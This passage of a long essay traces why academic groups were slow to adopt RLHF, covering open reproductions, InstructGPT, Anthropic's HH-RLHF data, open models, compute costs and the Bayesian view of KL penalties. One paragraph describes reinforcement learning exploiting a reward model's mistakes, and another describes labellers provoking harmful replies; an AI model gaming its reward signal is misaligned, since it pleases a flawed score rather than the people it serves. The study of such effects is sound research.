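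The prototype is useful evidence because Christiano had just helped to make the method work in games. He and Radford stopped even though they had the expertise, the interest and a company's computers. But Christiano gives no measurements, and a short trial that looked unpromising does not prove that the method could not work. University groups in Heidelberg and Maryland did get small improvements from recurrent networks in translation, where the model had already learned the task from reference translations.

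Christiano has also said that most of the follow-up work to RLHF did not work that well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. This work included methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge an answer, and splitting a hard question into easier parts. He had expected these methods to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and says he was wrong by about a factor of 100.

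He made these remarks from memory while discussing whether his work on RLHF had done harm. But they do not flatter him, since he offers them as the best argument that his early work had little impact. They suggest that the neglect of RLHF had two different causes. GPT-2 was good enough for a researcher who wanted better summaries or more cheerful sentences, but anyone studying how people might supervise AI systems on questions too hard for them to judge alone had reason to wait for a better model, and more hardware for fine-tuning would not have helped.

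### Open reproductions

In 2020, Leandro von Werra released TRL, an open library for training language models with reinforcement learning. It provided the PPO stage for GPT-2 in PyTorch, a framework popular with academics. Its introductory example trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a classifier in place of human judges. The early library had no code for training reward models, but most NLP groups could have written it themselves because that stage resembles ordinary supervised learning.

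TRL weakens the claim that academics had no usable code. From the autumn of 2020, they could download a PPO program, a pretrained model and more than 64,000 human comparisons for free. But TRL's toy example with film reviews still needed much more work to become a reliable research system, as the later reproductions show.

Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and von Werra published their reproduction of the 2019 style experiments in October 2023 and also presented it at ICLR (Huang, Liu and Von Werra 2024). They matched OpenAI's learning curves closely, but first had to get the old code to run. The code needed a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 processors, which they could rent only from Amazon. It failed on a single processor because it handled each large batch of text at once, and on newer processors because it relied on an old version of TensorFlow. Some of OpenAI's original training text had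 also been lost or damaged.

The most surprising obstacle was a difference between frameworks. Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters, divides each step by an estimate of the size of recent gradients, plus a small constant ε to avoid dividing by almost nothing. TensorFlow uses ε as it stands. After some rearrangement, PyTorch's version of the formula amounts to using

ε × √(1 − β₂ᵗ)

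where t is the number of updates so far and β₂ is usually 0.999. At the first update, this is about 3 per cent of ε. PyTorch therefore takes larger steps early in training, even when a programmer has copied every setting correctly.

Hugging Face reports that early in training the PyTorch version had moved about six times as far from the starting model as OpenAI's, measured by approximate KL divergence. The final results were similar for the smallest GPT-2, but KL divergence jumped suddenly with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A student could have tested the code on a small model, found nothing wrong and then failed on a larger one without knowing why.

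The team did not reproduce the 2019 summaries. A training run cost about $3,000. The reward rose during training, but the model wrote strange text and did not learn to copy relevant sentences from the source text, as the 2019 model had.

A reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 summarization experiment did not appear until March 2024. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used open models from the Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The team came from Hugging Face, Mila (a research institute linked to the Université de Montréal) and the Chinese company NetEase. The paper describes more than 20 details that a programmer has to get right, several of which could spoil a run without causing an error message.

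Many of these details concern the end of a summary. A language model marks the end of its text with a special token, which programmers often also use to pad short texts. The training code ignores padding, so it then ignores the end token too, and the model never learns to stop. The reward model also gives a meaningful score only at the end token. In one example, its score there was 0.65, but nearly all of its scores at earlier words were negative, some below −6. A program that read the score anywhere else would train the model on a meaningless number. If a summary had no end token, the team gave it a fixed score of −1, which also encouraged the model to be brief.

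OpenAI had not published its training code for the 2020 work, so the team had to guess some of these details. They inferred the rule about missing end markers from the 2019 code and the behaviour of OpenAI's released model.

With these details in place, larger models gave better results, as they had at OpenAI. The reward models were 63, 67 and 69 per cent accurate at the three sizes. Accuracy rose by about 2.2 percentage points with each doubling of model size, close to OpenAI's 1.8. The best 6.9-billion-parameter summarizer beat the human-written references nearly 80 per cent of the time, as judged by GPT-3.5, a commercial language model. This figure is therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's 2020 results. Evaluation had also become much easier, since in 2020 the team would have had to pay people to read the summaries.

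The smallest model, at one billion parameters, was unreliable. In two runs, the summarizer drifted very far from its starting point and began running words together without spaces. The reward model gave this text high scores, but GPT-3.5 preferred it to the references less than 20 per cent of the time. This supports the view that small models were a risky choice for academics. But poor settings could partly explain the failures, because Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for every stage and model size, whereas OpenAI tuned each separately and got good results at 1.3 billion parameters.

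They also needed powerful hardware. Even on machines with eight Nvidia H100 processors, which did not exist in 2020, they had to move two of the four networks into ordinary memory to train the largest model.

Both reproductions appeared after ChatGPT had made the method famous, and the 2023 post opens by mentioning that popularity, so the delays of about four years don't show how much work the reproductions took. Rahtz had reproduced the 2017 experiments by 2018, in eight months of spare-time work. The language-model experiments were reproduced more slowly partly because more could go wrong in them. OpenAI relied on specialists that few university groups had. Stiennon and colleagues thank 11 coworkers by name for pretraining the models, maintaining the computing systems and writing fast code for the processors.

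The timing also suggests that a lack of open models was not why the 2019 work was reproduced so late. Its style experiments used GPT-2, which had been freely available all along, and its hardware was already on the market in 2019. The main change before 2023 was that more people wanted to reproduce it. Greater interest can't be singled out as the main change for the 2020 work at 6.9 billion parameters, because suitable open models, better processors and cheap automatic judges had all arrived in the meantime.

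## InstructGPT, early 2022

OpenAI's earlier text models each did one job, such as continuing a story or summarizing a Reddit post. InstructGPT, announced in January 2022, was meant to follow any instruction a user typed. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. The paper followed in March and explained the method in detail, but OpenAI kept the models and nearly all the data private.

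### The three stages

About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI found through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI, supplied the human work. Ouyang and colleagues used it in three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** GPT-3 trained on 12,725 prompts with answers written by contractors. Contractors had also written 11,295 of the prompts, and customers the rest.
2. **Reward modelling.** For each of 33,207 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A reward model with 6 billion parameters trained on the rankings. Customers had written 26,584 of these prompts.
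3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered 31,144 customer prompts, and PPO trained it to raise its reward score, with a KL penalty. This stage needed no new labels. The model wrote about 256,000 answers, or roughly eight per prompt.

Ranking K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. The 33,207 rankings therefore contained about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, less any ties. OpenAI had released only 64,832 comparisons in 2020, but the new ones overlapped heavily, since one output could appear in up to eight of them. When the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The team solved this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together and averaging their losses. This also saved computation, because the reward model processed each output only once.

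Good prompts were hard to get. Customers seldom sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3, so contractors had to write the first ones. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on the contractors' demonstrations, offered it to customers in January 2021, and collected the prompts they typed into a web page for trying out models. Those made up most of the prompts for the second and third stages.

### What improved and what got worse

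Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They chose the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarization, where answers should use only the supplied text, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's.

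Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. They had not taken the screening test that OpenAI gave its main team, but they agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the main team. A university might therefore have obtained usable judgements from ordinary contractors, although OpenAI did not train a model on the unscreened group's labels.

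Reinforcement learning also made the models worse at some standard tests. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models without examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, questions about a passage | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
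| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

To reduce these losses, the team added a term to the quantity that training maximizes:

average of [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ · average of log π(z)

The first part is the reward with its KL penalty. The second part gives the model credit for predicting z, a passage of ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. Its weight is γ, which the team set to 27.8. The model trained on eight such passages for every answer it wrote, which doubled the training time.

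Mixing in pretraining data recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation but little on DROP. Reinforcement learning may not have been the main cause of the loss on DROP, since a model trained only on the contractors' demonstrations scored only 15.8. The team also tried a KL penalty 100 times the usual size on the smallest model, but it did not restore the scores. Labellers liked the models about equally with and without the mixing.

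### The cost in GPU-days

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the supervised stage of training their largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning stage took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Together, the two stages therefore took less than 2 per cent as much computation as pretraining.

An Nvidia V100 can perform at most 125 trillion half-precision operations a second. At 30 per cent of that rate, it delivers 0.0375 petaflop/s, so 60 petaflop/s-days would take 1,600 GPU-days. Four V100s would need more than a year, and they could not hold the model, whose parameters alone take up 350 gigabytes. At the cloud price used above for the 2020 experiments, the run would cost about $150,000. The newer A100, with a peak of 312 trillion operations a second, would need about 640 GPU-days at the same utilization.

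Training the 1.3-billion-parameter version took more than the 0.45 petaflop/s-days, or 12 GPU-days, that you get by scaling the 60 petaflop/s-days down in proportion to model size. This is because OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of InstructGPT, and the network that estimates scores also had 6 billion parameters. Both were more than four times as large as the model being trained.

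Counting each network separately gives a better estimate. Running a network takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training it takes about six. The table assumes that each of the 256,000 answers, together with its prompt, filled the 2,048 tokens the model could handle, and that each pretraining passage was the same length.

| Part of the 1.3-billion run | Operations per parameter per token | Petaflop/s-days |
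|---|---|---|
| Training the model on old passages | 6 | 0.38 |
| Writing answers, checking them against the frozen copy, and training on them | 10 | 0.08 |
| Running the 6-billion reward model | 2 | 0.07 |
| Running and training the 6-billion score estimator | 8 | 0.29 |
| Total | | 0.82 |

That is about 22 GPU-days on V100s, or roughly $2,000. The same method gives 62 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, close to the reported 60, so the assumptions are probably reasonable. Real answers were shorter than 2,048 tokens, which makes the estimate too high, but generating text one token at a time uses a processor inefficiently, which makes it too low.

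Twenty-two GPU-days is just above the limit of four processors for five days, but memory was the bigger problem. Training a 6-billion-parameter network in the usual way takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 96 gigabytes, which would fill four 24-gigabyte cards and leave no room for anything else. A university could have avoided this by making all four networks the same size, as Stiennon and colleagues had done. At 1.3 billion parameters each, the four networks would need about 47 gigabytes plus working space.

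As in 2020, the work took more than one successful run. OpenAI tried learning rates across a tenfold range on its two smaller models and five batch sizes on the smallest, and had people judge the results. Without the pretraining data, every run on the smaller models with a learning rate above about 0.000008 failed. OpenAI too ran short of compute, so it tested only two learning rates on the largest model.

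### What outsiders could not get

OpenAI's public repository held a description of the models, samples of their answers to benchmark questions, and a link to the labelling instructions. Outsiders could not download the weights, the customers' prompts, or the labellers' comparisons.

University researchers could pay to use the InstructGPT models. *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, gives the price as $0.0008 to $0.06 per thousand tokens, depending on the model. At the top price, 10,000 answers of 300 tokens would cost $180. Studying how the models behaved was therefore cheap, but paid access did not let anyone repeat the training or change one part of it to see what happened.

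Even academics who studied the models' behaviour could be misled about the effects of RLHF, because for most of 2022 the largest InstructGPT model on sale had not been through the published reinforcement learning stage. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method", and the company later disclosed the difference. As Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains, davinci-002 came from supervised fine-tuning on people's demonstrations and on highly rated samples from other models. Only its successor, davinci-003, released in late November 2022, used PPO and a reward model.

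OpenAI published its comparisons with the 2020 release, so a lack of labels cannot explain why academics ignored it. InstructGPT, in March 2022, described its method in detail, but academics had neither the labels nor the models. A shortage of labels, a shortage of base models, or a lack of interest could each explain why nobody replicated it, so the missing replication is weak evidence for any of them. Academics' attempts to replace the missing inputs are more informative, because people who do not want a result have no reason to look for a substitute.

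Replacing the labels would have been expensive but possible. If ranking the outputs for one prompt took ten minutes, at an illustrative $15 an hour, 33,207 rankings would cost about $83,000, not counting the cost of writing demonstrations or evaluating the finished model. Fewer rankings might have been enough, but a group could not have known in advance how many it needed.

Replacing the prompts was harder in one respect, because a university had no customers sending it requests. The obvious alternative was existing academic datasets, which Ouyang and colleagues tested by fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78 and 79 per cent of the time, respectively. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that a program can mark, such as classifying text or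 answering questions. These tasks made up only about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57 per cent. A group that wanted to study what users asked for therefore could not do so with the data the field had already collected.

### The success of the small model

By the end of 2021, universities could download models as large as OpenAI's smaller InstructGPT models. EleutherAI, an open research group, had released GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. If RLHF could make a 1.3-billion-parameter model more useful than the full GPT-3, universities seem not to have needed to wait for an open model as large as GPT-3, which weakens the base-model explanation.

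The preference for the small InstructGPT model over GPT-3 seems real. The comparison could have favored InstructGPT, because nobody had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and the test prompts came from people who were using InstructGPT. OpenAI checked for this and found that the small model still won when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples, and that the results were similar on prompts customers had written for GPT-3.

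But labellers were judging how well an answer served the user, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT had not gained GPT-3's knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size, whereas the larger versions improved. Its translations from French also fell from 30.7 to 25.8 BLEU, even with the pretraining data mixed in. In its announcement, OpenAI suggested that the method mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. A researcher could have learned a lot about instructions, tone or format from a small model, but could have drawn the wrong conclusion about truthfulness.

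The small model also benefited considerably from the large one. Its prompts came from customers of a service built on GPT-3, who would have had little reason to sign up for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. It was trained with a reward model larger than itself, and the labels came from a company that could pay 40 contractors. A university starting from GPT-Neo would have had a base model of the right size, but not the prompts, the reward model or the labels. The result shows that a small model can benefit from good feedback, but not that a group with only a small model could have obtained that feedback. For InstructGPT, the shortage of labels and prompts is the stronger explanation, and that shortage arose partly because universities had no model that people would pay to use.

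### Academic responses before ChatGPT

Three projects led largely by academic and non-profit researchers responded to InstructGPT within nine months of its announcement, each working around a different missing input.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) replaced the private instructions with public ones. The team, led by researchers at the University of Washington, Arizona State University and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, complained that companies had released little data and that outsiders could hardly retrain such large models. They put out a public call for tasks, and 88 people, some of them students doing a class project, contributed 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Each task had a written definition, and most had worked examples. Other contributors reviewed each task, typically over four to six rounds.

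They then fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on part of the collection and tested it on 119 English tasks of types it had not seen. It beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on a version of ROUGE. The test favored their model because the training and test tasks shared a format, and ROUGE scores a model on how closely its wording matches a reference answer. OpenAI had tested models on its customers' prompts and found the reverse, with InstructGPT beating models fine-tuned on public data. Both results can be true because the two teams measured different things.

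The project is good evidence that academics cared about instruction following and could organize a large data collection effort without a company's budget. But they collected tasks with known answers rather than comparisons, and used no reinforcement learning. Much of this data already existed in public datasets, whereas comparisons of open-ended answers would have required new judgements. A shortage of labels could explain their choice, but so could the field's habit of using tasks with reference answers and automatic scores.

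Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) at New York University worked through OpenAI's paid service instead. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, they asked whether written criticism could teach a model more than a choice between two outputs. InstructGPT summarized 100 Reddit posts, the researchers wrote feedback on each summary, and InstructGPT produced 20 revisions of each. A program selected the revision most similar in meaning to the feedback, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 selected revisions. Evaluators preferred the new model's summaries to human-written ones 51 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries and 35 per cent for InstructGPT. With only 100 test posts, the margin of error was about 5 points, so the advantage over fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries is uncertain.

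This approach avoided the cost of labels, since 100 comments take an afternoon or a few days to write. It also did not require a group to have its own processors. But the team depended on OpenAI, which provided free credits through a programme for academics. OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune InstructGPT, so the team fine-tuned GPT-3 instead. OpenAI also did not disclose the models' sizes, so the researchers relied on EleutherAI's estimates.

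Scheurer and colleagues also tested whether smaller models could use feedback. They asked models to remove specific offensive words from a sentence and counted how often the result was exactly right. The largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time, a version with an estimated 6.7 billion parameters 8.7 per cent, and the two smallest about 1 per cent. InstructGPT showed the same pattern. A small open model would therefore not have been enough for this kind of feedback, which supports the base-model explanation more directly than OpenAI's own results do. Comparisons require less of the model being trained, because it never has to interpret a comment.

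The third response, in October 2022, returned to reinforcement learning. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu et al., 2022) introduced an open training library and a benchmark of seven tasks, including translation, summaries and film reviews. The team came from the Fraunhofer institute IAIS in Germany, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, among other institutions. They couldn't compare their method with InstructGPT because OpenAI's dataset was private. They argued that a lack of open benchmarks and code was holding the field back and had contributed to reinforcement learning's bad reputation among language researchers.

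Most of their rewards were automatic measures, such as a classifier that scored how positive a review was. They also changed PPO, because they suspected that having a language model choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step made training unstable. Their version kept the KL penalty but allowed only tokens to which a slightly out-of-date copy of the model gave a high probability. With this method and supervised training together, a 220-million-parameter model outperformed a 3-billion-parameter model that had only supervised training. In another test, reinforcement learning with a learned reward beat supervised training that used five times as much data.

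Those experiments used models small enough for a university, so they are also evidence against the idea that small models couldn't produce publishable work. Reviewers were receptive by then, as NeurIPS published the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues in 2022. The complaint about private data is harder to weigh because it came from people who had already decided to work on reinforcement learning for text, so it is little evidence of why most of their colleagues had not. It does show what an interested group still lacked in October 2022, more than two years after OpenAI had released its comparisons of summaries. Researchers could have used those comparisons as a common test for summarization, but not for the range of requests that had made InstructGPT worth comparing with.

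## The HH-RLHF dataset and the months before ChatGPT

In April 2022, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between replies to a broad range of requests. HH stands for "helpful and harmless". When Ramamurthy and colleagues complained in October that the InstructGPT data was private, this alternative had been online for six months. Universities could also download language models with billions of parameters. Academics therefore had both preference data and large open models for about seven and a half months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, but they had no famous product to draw them to the subject.

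This period is the closest thing to a direct test of the competing explanations. Some academics should have started using the labels and models before December if a lack of them had been the only obstacle, but not if academics had been waiting for the subject to become popular.

### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

Labellers held open-ended conversations with a language model. At each turn the model generated two replies, the labeller picked one, and the conversation continued from there. In the helpfulness task, labellers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. A conversation usually produced about four comparisons. Labellers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice, and Bai and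 colleagues discarded the weakest preferences.

They collected the data in three rounds, mostly with models of 52 billion parameters.

| Round | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to behave as if it had just read examples of good conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, usually showing the best of 16 replies according to a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
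| Online | A series of RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The rounded figures add up to 162,000 comparisons, including 118,000 about helpfulness. *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, an entry in the Indian government's dataset catalogue, AIKosh, lists the licence as MIT, which lets anyone reuse the data, even commercially.

In April 2022, Anthropic published only the helpfulness comparisons and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. A university that downloaded the data that month had at most 118,000 comparisons, which was still nearly twice as many as OpenAI had released for summaries. Lambert listed both kinds of Anthropic data in a March 2023 talk about reproducing ChatGPT.

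Because of the missing comparisons, outsiders could not use the April release alone to study the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, one of the main new subjects of the work. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people would find more harmful, and assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful replies.

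On the other hand, the conversations supplied a stock of realistic requests, which InstructGPT's imitators had lacked. Anthropic reused 137,000 prompts from its own comparisons and had a large language model write another 369,000 by showing it about ten good examples at a time. Reinforcement learning worked about as efficiently on the generated prompts as on the human ones. A university without customers to supply prompts could have copied this approach.

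The labels were noisier than OpenAI's. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the labellers only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent in OpenAI's work on summaries. Bai and colleagues had selected labellers for how well they wrote and conversed instead of checking their choices, and did not expect labellers to verify facts. Labellers often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

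A small reward model could still learn much of what the data had to teach. For the helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues fitted a rough formula for accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model, and D is the number of comparisons. With 80,000 comparisons and natural logarithms, the formula gives 71.5 per cent for a model with 52 billion parameters, 70.0 per cent for one with 6 billion and 69.0 per cent for one with 1.3 billion. A university would have lost only 2.5 percentage points by using a model one-fortieth the size of Anthropic's.

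To measure how far reinforcement learning exploits a reward model's mistakes, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one to train the assistant and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the first was clearly scoring the assistant higher than the second was. Larger reward models were more robust. The experiment needed no new labels, so a university could have run a smaller version on the public data.

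### The open models and the hardware they needed

The table lists the main open models of the period. The last column estimates the memory that PPO would need with four networks of the listed size. The estimate uses 16 bytes per parameter for the two networks being trained and two bytes per parameter for the other two, and it excludes working space.

| Model | Developer | Release | Largest freely downloadable version | Memory for PPO |
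|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | 216 GB |
| T0 | BigScience, an international research project | October 2021 | 11 billion | 396 GB |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | 720 GB |
| OPT | Meta | May 2022 | 66 billion | 2,400 GB |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | 6,300 GB |
| Flan-T5 | Google | October 2022 | 11 billion | 396 GB |

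OPT and BLOOM also came in much smaller versions, and Meta gave researchers the 175-billion-parameter OPT on request. T0 and Flan-T5 were further along than a plain base model because they had already gone through instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B*, EleutherAI even published the weights of its largest model from every 1,000th step of training.

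GPT-J was the natural choice for a small group. By the method used above for InstructGPT, training it on 150,000 replies, with about 1,000 tokens for each conversation, would take about 0.21 petaflop/s-days, or 6 GPU-days on V100 processors. That estimate is probably too low, because the same method gives about 65 GPU-days for OpenAI's largest summarization run, which actually took 320. With the same inefficiency, the GPT-J run would take about 30 GPU-days and cost roughly $2,800 in the cloud. Training a reward model of the same size would take about 3 GPU-days before adjusting for inefficiency.

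The work was affordable, but it was hard to get enough memory. GPT-J needed nine 24-gigabyte cards, not counting working space, which was more than twice as many as the typical academic in the 2024 survey could use. A rented machine with eight 32-gigabyte processors could barely hold the four networks. Researchers could also save memory by freezing part of the model, which Lambert describes as common practice.

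University researchers would have had to write much of the software themselves. The open-source TRL library had offered PPO since 2020, but only for GPT-2. Splitting several large networks across processors is a different engineering problem, and there was no widely used public code for it until October 2022. Data and models were both available for seven and a half months before ChatGPT's release, but suitable code was available for only about the last seven weeks of that period.

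### What academic and non-profit groups produced

Academic groups worked on rewards for language models during these months, but they mostly used small models and automatic rewards. One of the most lasting contributions was mathematical.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, tried to make reinforcement learning simpler. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, objected that methods such as PPO often double the number of parameters in training and depend on specialised tricks to keep it stable. Their alternative works as follows:

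1. The language model writes text, and a program scores it.
2. The program sorts all the text collected so far into groups by score, five in most of the experiments, and gives each group a label.
3. The model trains in the ordinary way to predict the text in each group when given that group's label, with a KL penalty.
4. The researchers ask for text with the best label, add it to the collection and repeat.

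The new method needs no network to estimate future scores. The team applied it to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, using Google's automatic detector of rude or disrespectful comments as the reward. The model wrote 25 continuations for each test prompt. The original GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52 per cent of prompts. PPO reduced this to 4.4 per cent. The new method reduced it to 3.5 per cent, and its text was slightly more fluent than PPO's.

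Google's detector provided both the reward and the test scores, so the human comparison is a useful check. People judged the new model's text less toxic than the original's in 21 per cent of cases and more toxic in 7 per cent. On the same kind of prompts, they judged it less toxic than PPO's in 12 per cent of cases and more toxic in another 12 per cent, so the method's advantage over PPO was mainly its simplicity.

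Lu and colleagues listed rewards based on human preferences as future work. Their project cannot have started as a response to Anthropic's dataset, because they began sending text to the detector in January 2022.

At least three of the same people also worked on the library and benchmark by Ramamurthy and colleagues. Most of that project used automatic rewards too, because the researchers considered it often prohibitively expensive to have people judge every output during training. But it included a small experiment with the whole RLHF process, which shows how little an academic version could cost.

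The task was to write a sensible sentence containing a given set of words. The team showed each of 417 pairs of sentences to three paid workers and trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on the majority choices. The workers agreed only weakly, at 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team trained a 220-million-parameter T5 on this reward model and compared it with a version trained on METEOR, an automatic measure of overlap with reference sentences. People preferred the model trained on human feedback in 682 judgements and the METEOR version in 587.

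That is a win rate of 54 per cent, which is statistically significant if the judgements are independent. But several people judged each pair, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent judgements would provide. Still, about 1,250 judgements were enough to improve on an automatic measure. At a minute each and $15 an hour, they would have cost just over $300. With help from the Allen Institute and Google's cloud service, the team could also train a reward model 50 times as large as the model it was improving, so at least one group of academics and non-profit researchers had the hardware for more ambitious work.

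The benchmark also gave some support to the base-model explanation. On film reviews, where GPT-2 could already write a plausible continuation, PPO raised the sentiment score from 0.49 to 0.60, while supervised training reached only 0.54. On the sentence-writing task, T5 was nearly useless before training on the task, and reinforcement learning alone taught it to repeat parts of the prompt. The KL penalty made this worse by keeping the model close to a bad starting point. Supervised training before reinforcement learning solved much of the problem. A group could therefore make an adequate starting model for a narrow task without waiting for a larger one.

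*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and colleagues, 2022) asks what the penalized reward used in RLHF is really aiming for. Write π₀ for the starting model and r(x) for the reward of an answer x. The best possible model gives each answer the probability

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where β is the size of the penalty and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The starting model is the prior belief, and the reward acts as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues' argument rests on an identity, which with β written out is:

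average reward − β · KL(π, π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

RLHF maximizes the left side. Z does not depend on the model being trained, so the right side rises only when π moves closer to π*.

For example, suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and the less likely answer scores one point more. With β at 1, the ideal probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent. With β at 0.5, they are 35 and 65 per cent. With no penalty (β = 0), the model always gives the higher-scoring answer.

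The formula also explains why a weak base model is an obstacle. If the starting model gives an excellent answer one time in a million, and that answer's reward is five points higher than that of every other answer, training with β at 1 raises its frequency to only about 150 in a million.

In practice, though, training may not get close to the ideal model. Anthropic set its penalty coefficient at 0.001, so with a typical KL divergence of less than 100, the penalty was less than a tenth of a point. Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, and treats the result by Korbak and colleagues as suggestive of what real training does.

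Deriving the identity requires no processors, labels or base model, and OpenAI had described the KL penalty for text in 2019, so somebody could have published this analysis almost three years earlier. A shortage of equipment cannot explain the delay, which suggests that few theorists were studying the subject.

The most ambitious plan came from outside the universities. In October 2022 CarperAI, a new laboratory within EleutherAI, released trlX, which it called the first public code that could apply the method to models with billions of parameters. A week later it announced that it would train an open model to follow instructions, and that Scale AI and the start-up Humanloop would help collect the human feedback. Stability AI, which supported EleutherAI, reported raising $101 million that same week, according to TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models*.

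CarperAI said others had not done this already because companies had kept such models private or sold access to them, and because few organisations had the resources and expertise to build their own. CarperAI was promoting its own project, so it had a reason to stress these obstacles. But it also planned to gather new feedback even though Anthropic's comparisons were free, which suggests it did not think the public data was enough for a general assistant.

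This announcement came six weeks before ChatGPT, so some people outside the large companies wanted open RLHF even before ChatGPT's release, although CarperAI's partners included several firms with commercial interests.

### What RLHF did to small models

The strongest evidence that academics needed better base models comes from Anthropic's experiments. Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested each one before and after RLHF on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average score of the small models and raised that of the two largest. With worked examples, RLHF left the scores of the two largest about the same.

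"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reported that models below about 10 billion parameters did worse on many evaluations after RLHF, a loss it called an "alignment tax." It tested no models between about 3 billion and 13 billion parameters, so the loss could have stopped anywhere in that range, which included several of the most practical open models.

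| Size of Anthropic's model | Average score after RLHF, without examples | Open models of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million to about 3 billion | Lower | GPT-2, GPT-Neo, smaller versions of OPT and T0 |
| Between about 3 and 13 billion | Not tested | GPT-J, OPT 6.7B, T0 and Flan-T5 at 11 billion |
| 13 and 52 billion | Higher | OPT 13B, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT 30B |

Open models large enough to avoid the tax were available from February 2022, before Anthropic released its data, but they were hard to train with RLHF. By the estimate above, PPO on a 13-billion-parameter model needs 468 gigabytes of memory, nearly all the memory of six of the largest A100 processors. So universities that wanted to avoid the tax lacked hardware for the RLHF stage more than they lacked a suitable model. If a university could manage only GPT-2, its model was too small, and if it could manage GPT-J, it would have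 had to try RLHF to find out whether that model was large enough.

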